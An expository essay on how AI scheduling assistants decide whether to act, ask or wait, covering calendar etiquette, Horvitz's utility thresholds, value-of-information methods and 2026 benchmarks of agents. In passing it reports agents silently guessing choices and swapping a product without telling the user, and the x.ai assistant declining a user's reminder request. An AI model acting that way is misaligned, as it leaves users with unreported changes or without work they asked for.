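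Whether a person needs reminders can change with their job. The designer Don Norman told Grudin that reminders had been a nuisance when he was an executive with a secretary. After he gave up that job, he missed two meetings in one week, one of them while sitting at his desk.

In *Polite Personal Agents*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2006) surveyed 42 users of personal agents. Ten percent didn't mind interruptions, 14% wouldn't tolerate any, and the other 76% would accept one if the reason was important and relevant to them. Most users therefore want an assistant to weigh the disruption against the benefit before interrupting, which requires some idea of what they consider important.

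### A free slot can be the wrong choice

The second set of rules concerns people who never asked for the assistant. Mistakes towards them, unlike mistakes towards the user, may not reach the person who can correct them. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 1,148 Clippy memes and found that they often show Clippy as a disruptive go-between for its user and other people. This was mostly a joke in Clippy's day, but an assistant that emails Dana really does act as a go-between.

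Research on shared calendars shows how much etiquette an ordinary invitation involves. In *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software*, Palen and Grudin studied Microsoft and Sun Microsystems in the mid-1990s, when nearly everyone at both companies had started to keep a calendar online.

At Microsoft, employees could see only when a colleague was free or busy. They picked a free time and sent a proposal without asking first, and the recipient accepted or declined with a keystroke. This was normal inside the company, but outsiders could find it very blunt, especially when a stranger proposed a one-to-one meeting. At Sun, employees could read one another's appointments in full. They usually checked the calendars, then sent an ordinary email suggesting a time.

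These customs grew out of the software's default settings. Microsoft's calendar hid the details by default and Sun's showed them, and about four-fifths of users at each company never changed the setting. An assistant that sends Dana a bare invitation may therefore be polite at one company and rude at another. Dana's earlier invitations are probably the best guide.

Both calendar programs could also find a time when everyone was free, but people at Sun and Microsoft hardly used this feature except for very large meetings. In an automatic search, as the blog post *Antisocial software* puts it, "All free time looks equivalently free." People reading an open calendar could do better by inference. They knew, for instance, that a colleague with a meeting across town would need half an hour to get back, even if her calendar showed that time as empty. They could also guess which of her appointments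 would be easiest to move.

In the coffee example, suppose Thursday's budget meeting starts at 10 a.m., Dana is senior to the user, and the assistant can see when both of them are free.

| Time | Calendars | What the calendars leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4:30 p.m. | Both free | Dana's previous meeting ends at 4:30 on the other side of town |
| Wednesday, noon | Both free | It is Dana's only break that day |
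| Thursday, 9:30 a.m. | Both free | Dana would have to take a position minutes before defending it in front of others |
| Wednesday, 8:30 a.m. | Dana free, user busy | The user is at the gym and can go another day. Dana is at her desk by 8 and has nothing until 10 |

The first three times satisfy every constraint the assistant can see, but each would require something of Dana that the user wouldn't have asked for. The Thursday slot could look like an ambush, though it is the most tempting because it is close to both the meeting and the deadline. A search for free slots would exclude the best time.

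Schiaffino and Amandi describe a simpler case in which the agent has the missing information. A hypothetical user is arranging a meeting for a Saturday when everyone appears to be free, but the agent has learned that one participant never attends meetings on Saturdays. It can warn the user, suggest another date or say nothing. Some users want only the warning and others want the new date, so the agent has to accommodate both preferences.

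### Whose calendar gives way

Choosing the gym slot was easy because it affected nobody else. If the user had a weekly talk with a junior colleague at that hour instead, the assistant would have to decide whether Dana's convenience mattered more than the colleague's.

An assistant needs some ranking of meetings to decide which one to move, but it shouldn't show the ranking to anyone. Palen and Grudin describe a calendar that Beard and colleagues built in 1990, in which everyone could see the priority people gave each meeting. It did well in controlled experiments, but in real offices users were reluctant to set priorities because anything less than "high" could offend the colleague concerned. An assistant makes the same mistake if it tells Dana that it can "move a less important meeting", particularly if she knows whose meeting it is.

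Accepting an invitation also takes more judgment than it seems. An executive secretary at Boeing told Grudin that she was trying to stamp out email invitations, though another administrator she worked with loved them. Before, her executive had asked her to schedule any meeting people proposed, and she could point out the risk of seeing that person at that time and place. Now he sometimes accepted with one click before she knew about the invitation. She might then have to cancel, which was trickier than declining.

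Her objection limits the idea that scheduling errors are easy to undo. Deleting the entry takes a second, but the assistant has already told the other person yes, and that person will wonder what changed. When an assistant isn't sure whether the user wants a meeting, leaving the invitation unanswered for an hour does less damage than accepting it provisionally.

Rank also affects what an assistant may reveal. About 90% of Boeing's employees let colleagues read their calendars, but executives hid even their free and busy times because whom they met and when was sensitive. If a director's assistant sends Dana a list of every open hour next week, it reveals information that even the director's own staff can't see. Suggesting two or three times would reveal much less.

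### How to say no

The wording of a refusal can cause offense even when the refusal itself doesn't. Suppose Dana suggests meeting on Thursday at 9 a.m., when the user has a medical appointment. "Thursday morning is difficult, but would Tuesday or Wednesday suit you?" protects the user's privacy and shows that she wants to meet. "She has a more important commitment" implies that somebody else matters more than Dana. "She'll be at the clinic" is polite and accurate, but reveals something the user may not have told her own family. Clicking "decline" keeps the appointment private, but Dana can't tell whether the user objects to the time or to meeting at all.

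The right wording also depends on what Dana can check. If she can see only when the user is free or busy, "I'm tied up then" is enough for any hour marked busy. If the user wants to keep an empty afternoon for writing, the same sentence will look like a snub or a lie to anyone who opens the user's calendar. An assistant could invent an appointment to fill the afternoon, but that would deceive Dana in the user's name, which few users would expect when they ask it to arrange coffee.

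### Booking links and AI senders

A booking link opens a web page where the recipient picks one of the sender's free times. This suits a hair salon, whose customers expect to fit in with its opening hours. It is more delicate between colleagues, because the person asking for the favor leaves the other to find a time. Palen and Grudin describe a similar imbalance in the 1980s, when shared calendars failed partly because ordinary staff had to maintain them while managers and secretaries got most of the benefit.

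Dana could find a scheduling link from a junior colleague presumptuous, because it asks her to work around the colleague's week, or deferential, because it lets her choose the time. *Antisocial software* favors a compromise in which the sender offers a few times and the recipient picks one. For the coffee, a short message suggesting two times near Dana's office, and offering to work around her schedule if neither suits, would be unlikely to come across either way.

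A message from an AI assistant may also suggest that the sender has high rank. At Boeing, managers and executives had people to handle their calendars and most other employees didn't, so Dana may feel that a colleague who writes through an assistant is acting self-important. That impression should fade if everyone has an assistant, but she may then conclude that the coffee wasn't worth a personal message. Both reactions are guesses, because the calendar studies predate such assistants.

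Recipients don't always seem to know that they are dealing with software. MIT Technology Review's *Is Now a Good Time to Meet Your New Virtual Assistant?* (2015) reports that its writer, an early user, exchanged a couple of emails with Amy, x.ai's scheduling assistant, before realizing that it wasn't a person.

Amy also had a rule about which messages to send. When the writer asked it to remind a colleague to bring his laptop to a meeting, it declined. It replied that it wrote to guests only about scheduling, so that they would treat its emails as urgent, and that the reminder would have more impact coming from the writer. The refusal was inconvenient, but the same reasoning applies to the coffee with Dana. An assistant can settle the time and the café, but if the user hopes to win Dana's support before a difficult meeting, she may do better to write the first line herself.

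These rules affect two factors in the earlier formula for noticed errors. An invitation has a recipient whose rank, habits and feelings matter, which adds open details and raises $G$. Code has fewer such details, though a coding agent can also offend a reviewer with a curt reply. Manners may also lower $d$, the share of errors that the user notices. If the assistant is blunt, Dana sees it, but the user sees only that Dana accepted. Few people would write back to criticize the tone of a coffee invitation, so the user may never learn why Dana has become slower to reply.

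## Deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing

If Dana never mentions that an invitation was blunt or badly timed, neither the user nor the assistant can learn from the mistake. The assistant therefore has to judge beforehand whether to send the invitation, ask the user something first or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how software could make this choice. A *mixed-initiative interface* lets either the user or the software take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read email and offered to open the calendar.

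### How LookOut handled an email

When the user opened a message, LookOut ran a text classifier on the header, subject and body to estimate the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule something. Its developers had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier kept learning in use, because LookOut stored a message as another relevant example if she opened the calendar soon after reading it.

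LookOut used this probability to choose between doing nothing, asking whether she wanted help and going ahead. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the text. It counted relative dates from the day the sender wrote the email, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It could also interpret phrases such as "later in the week" and "grab lunch". It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct and save.

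LookOut's mistakes did limited harm. If it guessed the wrong time, the user was still near the right place in her calendar. If it did nothing when she wanted help, she could click its icon to start the same analysis herself. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud. If she said "go away", it nodded and disappeared. If she didn't answer, it waited for a time that depended on the probability that she wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

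### The two thresholds

Horvitz gives each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. Let $p$ be the probability that she wants to schedule something. Acting has utility $A_1$ if she does and $A_0$ if she doesn't, and $D$ (for dialogue) and $W$ stand for asking and waiting in the same way. The expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{act}) = pA_1 + (1-p)A_0$$
$$EU(\text{ask}) = pD_1 + (1-p)D_0$$
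$$EU(\text{wait}) = pW_1 + (1-p)W_0$$

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against $p$, and the best option is whichever line is highest. Waiting usually wins when $p$ is low and acting when it is high. Asking is a compromise, less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one. Setting the lines equal in pairs gives the two thresholds:

$$p_{\text{wait/ask}} = \frac{W_0 - D_0}{(W_0 - D_0) + (D_1 - W_1)} \qquad p_{\text{ask/act}} = \frac{D_0 - A_0}{(D_0 - A_0) + (A_1 - D_1)}$$

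In the first formula, $W_0 - D_0$ is the utility lost by asking a needless question instead of waiting, and $D_1 - W_1$ is the utility gained by asking a useful one. The table gives an example with invented utilities.

| Option | She wants to schedule | She doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 | $0.2 + 0.8p$ |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 | $0.8 + 0.05p$ |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 | $1 - 0.6p$ |

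The first threshold is $0.2/0.65$, or about 0.31, and the second is $0.6/0.75$, or 0.80. "It was good to see you at lunch on Thursday" might have a $p$ of 0.1, so LookOut should do nothing. "Are you free for lunch on Thursday?" might have a $p$ of 0.9, so it should open the calendar. For "We must have lunch some time", with a $p$ of 0.5, LookOut should ask, because asking is worth 0.825, doing nothing 0.7 and acting 0.6. If LookOut couldn't ask, it should act only when $p$ is above about 0.57.

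The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar window is worse when the user is absorbed in other work and less bad on a large screen, where it covers less. If her concentration lowers $A_0$ from 0.2 to 0 and nothing else changes, LookOut should act only when the probability is above 0.84. If she is in a hurry, a missed chance to help is worse for her, and LookOut should step in at a lower probability.

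Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut chose correctly, so his paper is evidence that the method can run in a working program, but not that it helped users.

### Doing less, and choosing the moment

When LookOut couldn't identify a day, it showed the whole week and left the user to pick. Horvitz generalizes this into a principle of doing less but doing it correctly. Suppose that opening the right day is worth 1, opening the wrong day 0.5, and showing the week 0.8 whichever day is right. If LookOut's best guess has a chance $r$ of being right, opening that day is worth $0.5 + 0.5r$ on average, which exceeds 0.8 only when $r$ is above 0.6. Showing the week saves the user less work than a correct guess would, but she doesn't have to answer a question and isn't committed to a day. An assistant that is unsure of the café could similarly write to Dana suggesting "somewhere near your office".

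LookOut also had to decide when to offer help. The developers recorded how long several users read a message before they turned to scheduling. This time increased with message length along a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. LookOut waited for the time given by a standard curve, though it could also fit a timing model to one user's habits or wait for a fixed period.

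An assistant can also learn more by waiting. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) count this as part of the value of staying silent in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer help unasked, because the assistant can still step in later. If the user will hear by noon whether Thursday's budget meeting has moved, an assistant that waits until noon to invite Dana may not need to ask about the deadline.

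Once an assistant has started on a task, the answer to a clarifying question can come too late to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed details from agents' instructions and supplied them at fixed points during the work. In one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three tries 78% of the time, almost as often as agents that knew it from the start (80%). Agents that learned it after 30% of the work succeeded 50% of the time, and those that learned it after 70% did no better than agents that never learned it (about 40%).

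When agents didn't know which data to use, getting the answer still helped somewhat until about halfway through the task. Agents that got it 90% of the way through did worse than agents that never got it, with 25% succeeding compared with 33%. Some of these percentages come from very few tasks, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

In the coffee request, asking about the café a minute before the invitation goes out is almost as useful as asking at the start. Once the invitation has gone out, the answer can only lead to a second message.

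### Why small tasks leave details unsettled

When mistakes matter less, an unwanted action might be worth 0.7 instead of 0.2, and a missed one 0.8 instead of 0.4. The utilities of asking stay at 0.85 and 0.8, because a question takes the same attention even when the subject is trivial. Acting is then worth $0.7 + 0.3p$ and waiting is worth $1 - 0.2p$. At $p = 0.6$, acting and waiting are both worth 0.88, while asking is worth 0.83. Asking is never the best option, because it beats waiting only when $p$ is above 0.8 and beats acting only when $p$ is below 0.4.

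A short condition shows when this happens. If the right choice is always worth 1, let $F$ be the loss from an unwanted action, $M$ the loss from a missed one, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the losses from asking when she does and doesn't want help. Asking is best at some probability only if

$$\frac{c_1}{M} + \frac{c_0}{F} < 1$$

The sum is $0.15/0.6 + 0.2/0.8 = 0.5$ in the first example and $0.15/0.2 + 0.2/0.3$, about 1.42, in the second. If both kinds of mistake in the first example were half as bad, the sum would be 1, and asking would no longer be worthwhile. Tang and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of options whose expected utilities are straight lines, and also find that some options may never be best.

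The user makes a similar calculation when she writes the request. In the earlier illustration, omitting a detail lost her three seconds on average, less than the five she needed to type it. If reading and answering a question would take her ten seconds, the assistant is also right not to ask. Both have good reason to leave the details open, even though many of her invitations will then contain an error.

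Such an invitation doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant was careless or that the user should have said more. The same reasoning applies to technical work if the stakes are as low. Somebody who wants a throwaway script to rename some holiday photos has little reason to specify it fully, and a coding agent has little reason to question her about it.

Three things can make asking more worthwhile. First, the error rate may be higher. At the rate *iPrefBench* found for details that only the user could supply, a ten-second question is worth asking. Second, the user's answer may also settle the same detail for later errands. Third, one question may settle several details at once, so the assistant needs a way to choose among questions.

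### What a question is worth

A user who types "Set up coffee with Dana next week" has already answered the question that LookOut tried to settle. She wants a meeting, so $p$ is 1 and the remaining doubt is about the details. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. For a question $j$ with possible answers $y$, it is

$$\text{VoI}(j) = \sum_y P(y \mid j)\,\max_a EU(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

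The last term is the expected utility of the best action $a$ the assistant could take now. The sum is the expected utility of the best action it could take after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The assistant subtracts the utility lost by asking from the result, and asks only if the remainder is positive.

Suppose the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user wants a café near Dana's office and a 40% chance that she wants one halfway. If it chooses the wrong location, she loses five minutes. It also estimates that she is equally likely to want thirty or forty-five minutes, and if it chooses the wrong length, she loses fifteen seconds. Answering each question takes her ten seconds.

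| Question | Expected loss if the assistant guesses | Value after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Near Dana or halfway? | 120 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Thirty or forty-five minutes? | 7.5 seconds | −2.5 seconds |
| Do you take milk? | 0 seconds | −10 seconds |

The assistant should ask about the place and guess the length. The milk question has no value because no answer would change the invitation, however unsure the assistant is of the answer. Tang and colleagues add that such a question may still be worth asking as a courtesy.

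In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models carry out this calculation. The model gives a probability for each thing the user might want and proposes a few questions. For each question, it predicts the possible answers and works out how each would change its probabilities and its best action. It asks the question with the highest net value, then repeats the process until no question is worth asking.

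In two guessing games, a correct answer earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a disease. The method guessed at lower confidence for animals. In one example, with 0.05 points deducted per question, it stopped after eight questions and named the animal correctly at 55% confidence. With a patient, it continued to a thirteenth question, whereas a rule of stopping at 90% confidence would have given a wrong diagnosis after nine. In a flight-choosing task, GPT-4.1 did as well with an average of 1.5 questions as with a fixed four.

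Dong and colleagues report that the method equaled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It did worst when the penalty for asking a question was large relative to what the answer could improve, as in small errands. In the guessing games, with a penalty of 0.2 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.96 points using the method, while asking nothing scored 0. In a shopping task with a penalty of 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the method and 0.54 without asking anything. The models seem to have overestimated how much the answers would help.

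### Training a model to ask better questions

Calculating the value of every possible question takes many calls to a model. In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues at MIT described a way to instead train the model to judge which questions are worth asking, using image generation as the task. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid 1 to 15 from each description, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request.

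The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It sent its questions to a second language model playing the user, which had the full description but was told to answer only those questions. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that this description contained.

When the simulated user was patient enough to answer every question and the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. The gain came from better questions rather than better guesses, since with no questions allowed, the untrained model recovered 14.8% of the details and the trained one 13.6%.

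The trained model asked too few questions when it could decide when to stop. With the patient user, it asked about two fewer questions than there were hidden details. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version on simulated users who might stop answering at any moment, and it asked nearly five too few. Across the settings, recovery fell by an average of 7 to 13 percentage points. During training, both versions had to keep asking until they reached a set number of questions or the user lost patience. They never practiced deciding when to stop, which may explain these results.

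The value of information depends on how much each detail matters, but the training reward counted every hidden detail equally. Pranav M R and colleagues compared equal weighting with a version in which a language model had weighted the details by importance, and the results were almost identical. Equal weights may be reasonable for a faithful copy of a photograph, but for a coffee invitation they would make the length of the meeting as important as the deadline.

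They then tested the assistant on 76 people in 456 sessions, six per person. In each session, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Half the sessions used the trained model and half the untrained one.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
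| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, people answered fewer questions, finished about a minute and a half sooner and got pictures closer to the photograph. The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first request, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so both gains are small. The trained model's questions were also about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, and the study didn't measure how tiring people found them.

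The conditions favored asking questions more than an errand would. Participants had the photograph in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted and could look up any answer. Their first requests had a median length of 74 words, more than ten times the length of the coffee request. They also earned a bonus for good results. Because both assistants asked questions, the comparison shows that better questions led to better results than worse ones, but it doesn't show that a slightly closer picture was worth seven minutes of work.

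### Rewarding information instead of value

An agent that uses software tools can learn from a failed step that it lacks a detail. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a paper from June, built on this. After each tool call, a small separate model decides whether to ask the user something. In training, its reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

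$G$ is the text of the user's true goal, $n$ is the number of word pieces in it, $x$ is the record of the work so far, and $Q$ and $A$ are the question and its answer. The reward is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal, and zero if the model asks nothing. A pointless exchange can lower that probability, which makes the reward negative. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, so that vague ones would not earn a reward.

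Deng and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. With an untrained model more than four times the size, which asked about twice as many questions, success fell slightly to 23.0%.

Missing details caused only some of the failures. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague requests and on 18% when it had the full request from the start, so most of its failures had other causes. As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, success climbed from about 15% to over 21%, then leveled off or fell. They think the longer conversation distracted the agent. Horvitz's calculation includes only a question's effect on the user, but for these agents each question also seems to make later mistakes more likely.

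This reward measures how much information an answer gives the assistant, not how much it helps the user. In the coffee example, the question about length resolves 1 bit of uncertainty, slightly more than the 0.97 bits for the question about place, because its two answers are equally likely. An assistant that maximized information would therefore ask about length, even though the answer is worth less than the time the user spends giving it. The method also requires the true goal during training. Researchers can supply it for simulated customers, but with a real user it is what the assistant is trying to find out.

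### Who sets the utilities

Every result so far depends on someone choosing the utilities. LookOut came with defaults, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Most users probably wouldn't do either, since most of the people Palen and Grudin studied never changed even their calendar's privacy setting, which is much easier to understand than the utility of an unwanted dialogue box. So in practice, the company that makes an assistant decides how often it interrupts.

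A company could try to learn the utilities from what users accept. Tang and colleagues warn against rewarding acceptance directly, because the assistant would learn to pick moments when people say yes easily. Its evidence would also be one-sided, because a rejected suggestion leaves a record, but when the assistant stays silent it usually can't tell whether the user needed help. LookOut partly avoided this by noting when users opened the calendar on their own.

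Horvitz's utilities also count only how outcomes affect the user. Suppose counting Dana's trouble lowers the value of an unwanted invitation in the low-stakes example from 0.7 to 0.4. The assistant should then act only if the probability that the user wants the invitation is above 0.75, instead of 0.6. Asking is still never the best option, so the assistant would hold back more often without asking more questions.

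An assistant shouldn't take some actions without permission, however useful they would be. If it treats revealing the user's medical appointment as merely undesirable, a sufficiently convenient meeting time could outweigh that concern. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a constraint that removes forbidden actions before the assistant compares the remaining options. Only explicit consent can lift this constraint. A user who has accepted the last ten invitations hasn't consented to the assistant discussing her health. If the assistant is unsure whether it has permission, it can still ask.

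### Overconfident probabilities

A probability is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence with its success rate on shopping, household and web tasks. Its confidence was too high in every test, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points.

Suppose an assistant reports $p = 0.85$ when the true figure is 0.6. In the first example it will act, which is really worth 0.68, when asking would have been worth 0.83. In the low-stakes example it will also act, but acting and waiting are equally good there when $p = 0.6$, so the mistake makes no difference. Poor calibration matters less in small tasks, though a larger error would still matter. If the true figure were 0.3, acting in the low-stakes example would be worth 0.79 and waiting 0.94.

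A designer can't fix the problem by setting one cautious threshold for every model, either. Matsnev had five models rate how incomplete a request was, from 0 to 1, and told them to ask a question if the rating was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.75 on household tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 asked questions on about 98% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 on about 4%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that placed pieces by following ambiguous instructions. The models asked more often when they were unsure which of several pieces was meant, but their degree of uncertainty was a poor predictor of which placements would be wrong.

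A model may fail to act on sound numbers. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models either answer quiz questions themselves or consult an expert in exchange for a score deduction. At the largest deduction, even a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer from the model. The models still consulted the expert between 21% and 94% of the time. Introducing a small deduction made four of them consult the expert more often.

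The models could read the numbers but weren't good at combining them. They picked the better option in 59% to 69% of cases when given the accuracies and penalties, and in 83% to 99.7% when given the two expected scores already worked out. Scores rose by about 0.2 points per question when You and colleagues moved the decision to a simple rule outside the model. Answering quiz questions is very different from inferring a user's intentions, but the result supports LookOut's design, in which a model estimated the probability and ordinary code did the comparison.

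### Options nobody listed

The calculation compares only the options included in it. The low-stakes example, in which asking was never best, left out a quieter option that LookOut offered. Users could have it put a red check mark on its icon when it would have acted, and point at the icon to see what it proposed. Suppose the mark is worth 0.9 if the user wants help and 0.97 if she doesn't, because it is easy to ignore. It is then the best option for any $p$ between about 0.23 and 0.73. The finding that small tasks leave little room for an option between acting and waiting therefore holds only when that option is a question that demands an answer.

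A single probability also leaves out much of the uncertainty. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz wrote that assistants are unavoidably uncertain about people's goals, the accuracy of their own solutions and whether to step in at all. LookOut's $p$ was the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, so it didn't account for the chance that LookOut would fill in the appointment incorrectly.

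Possible goals are harder to list than possible actions. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that nobody can list a user's possible goals before a conversation begins, and that goals change as people talk. Its method keeps a set of guesses about the user's goals in ordinary language and revises them during the conversation. This helps if the model generates the right goal at some point.

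Suppose the user wants coffee with Dana only to win her support before the budget meeting, and a phone call tonight would do that better. An assistant comparing cafés and hours will never consider the call. Asking "Why do you want to meet Dana?" might bring up that option, but Dong and colleagues' method allows only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because it has to predict every answer in advance. The assistant can't assign value to an answer it hasn't predicted, so the formula tends to undervalue open questions.

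## How well current agents infer and ask

Before an assistant can weigh the value of asking about a detail, it must notice that the user left the detail open. It must then judge whether the user's past behavior settles the detail or only the user can. *iPrefBench*, the source of the error rates quoted earlier, measures how well agents do both. Ning and colleagues, at Ohio State University and Apple, published it in October 2026.

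### An invented user with a long history

The test runs on a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps, which hold the data of Jordan Avery, an invented user. Before each task, the agent receives Jordan's activity history, a list of 3,051 dated events such as restaurant bookings, bank transfers and workouts. It then views the phone through screenshots, acts by tapping and typing, and can ask Jordan a question at any point. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

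Each of the 130 requests in iPrefBench leaves something out. A missing detail is *inferable* if the user's history settles it and *ask-only* if only the user can supply it. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the restaurant is inferable from past bookings, but the hour and the number of guests are ask-only because they depend on the occasion. The average task has about two inferable details and 0.89 ask-only ones. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish historical data, which describe the user, from data that arise during a task, which show what the user wants now.

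A checklist for each task covers the required actions, such as making a reservation, and the choices that depend on the user, such as the restaurant and the hour. The agent completes the task only if it satisfies every item. Two further scores measure its questions:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{ask-only details it asked about}}{\text{all ask-only details}} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\text{ask-only details it asked about}}{\text{all pieces of information it requested}}$$

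Suppose an agent booking a table at the user's usual restaurant needs to ask for the hour and the number of guests. If it asks only for the hour, its precision is 1 but its recall is one half, so it has to guess the number of guests without telling the user. If it asks for the hour, the number of guests and the restaurant, then asks for the hour again, its recall is 1 but its precision is one half, because it bothered the user with two unnecessary questions out of four.

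### Better with the phone than with the user

| Agent | Required actions completed | Tasks completed | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.26 |
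| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 47.7% of the tasks. Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring, since one wrong choice fails the whole task. Opus 5 got 69.4% of user-dependent choices right, and the average task has 2.87 of them. If its errors were independent, it would get every choice right in about $0.694^{2.87}$, or 35%, of tasks. It did better than that, presumably because its errors clustered in harder tasks. Many failed tasks may contain only one wrong choice, and some of those might not bother a real user much.

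The agents asked too few questions, even though all of them were prompted to ask instead of guessing when a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it confidently. Opus 5 had the highest recall, but it asked about only 44.2% of the ask-only details, sending 46 questions in 130 tasks. Nearly every question the agents asked was specific and easy to answer.

Some guesses were right. Kimi K3 asked about 15.9% of the ask-only details but got 39.3% of the ask-only choices right, though the comparison is approximate because Ning and colleagues averaged the two figures differently. Someone who saw only the finished bookings couldn't tell these lucky guesses from good judgment.

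### Four kinds of error

Ning and colleagues read through the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They sorted the wrong choices by where the right answer lay and whether the agent had noticed that there was a choice to make:

- **Silent default.** The agent overlooks an ask-only detail and accepts the app's preset value. One agent had to book a round trip for "a few days coming up" and kept the dates that the flight app had filled in.
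- **Silent guess.** The agent notices an ask-only detail but settles it alone. Jordan wanted a ride with friends, and the agent assumed a group of at most four. There were five.
- **Missed inference.** The agent overlooks a preference that the history reveals. Jordan chooses a type of seat for every restaurant booking, usually the bar at a Japanese pub. The agent booked such a pub without choosing a seat.
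- **Wrong inference.** The agent consults the history but draws the wrong conclusion. Jordan asked it to record "my usual morning workout", and it started a run, although Jordan had switched to cycling a month earlier.

One run can contain several of these errors. The agent that overlooked the seat also kept the app's default of two guests and chose the first free slot, 7 p.m., although Jordan wanted a table for three at 7:30. At least one of the four errors occurred in 89% of Sonnet 5's failed tasks and 84% of Qwen's.

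The errors need different remedies. Qwen's written reasoning often covered whether to ask the user but ended with an argument for guessing. A better rule for choosing between asking and guessing could reduce those errors. It would not fix the errors with flight dates, because the agent never treated the dates as uncertain and so had no probability to put into the rule.

### When the past is a poor guide

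In 11 of the tasks, the request contradicts a habit. For example, Jordan usually takes the cheapest ride but asks for a premium one for a special trip. In 10 others, the user's recent behavior differs from their long-run pattern, such as choosing aisle seats for several months after years of choosing window seats. Agents chose wrongly more often in both groups than on the test as a whole, though they carried out the required actions about as well.

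In another 13 tasks, Jordan's preferred option is unavailable, and the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions. They still handled some of these tasks badly. One agent searched for an unavailable steak under ten terms until it reached its 50-step limit. Another replaced a cream-colored tumbler with a "Rose Quartz" one without mentioning the change, although Jordan would have accepted black. With so few tasks in each group, the differences between groups are only suggestive.

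A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) altered well-specified tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify so that the agent had to consult the user. Some of the 516 tasks leave out a detail. Some are impossible as stated, such as forwarding an email to an address that doesn't exist. Others need the user's approval because, say, a price has risen.

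The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. Among tasks with only one kind of difficulty, it completed 61.8% of the impossible ones, 60.8% of those needing approval and 50.0% of the underspecified ones. Most of the other models also did worst on underspecified tasks. Agents seem to react more readily to obstacles than to missing details. A failed email or an out-of-stock notice interrupts an agent's work, but nothing on the screen shows that the user never mentioned a date.

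### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

An agent can also apply a preference that has no bearing on the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help her sleep. An assistant that finds the preference in its memory may recommend fast tracks.

A January study gave models a request and a stored preference and asked whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or determine it. When the right answer was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time, while the four models were correct between 6% and 38% of the time. When there were three to eight irrelevant preferences, people dismissed them all in 75% of cases, and no model did so in more than 12%.

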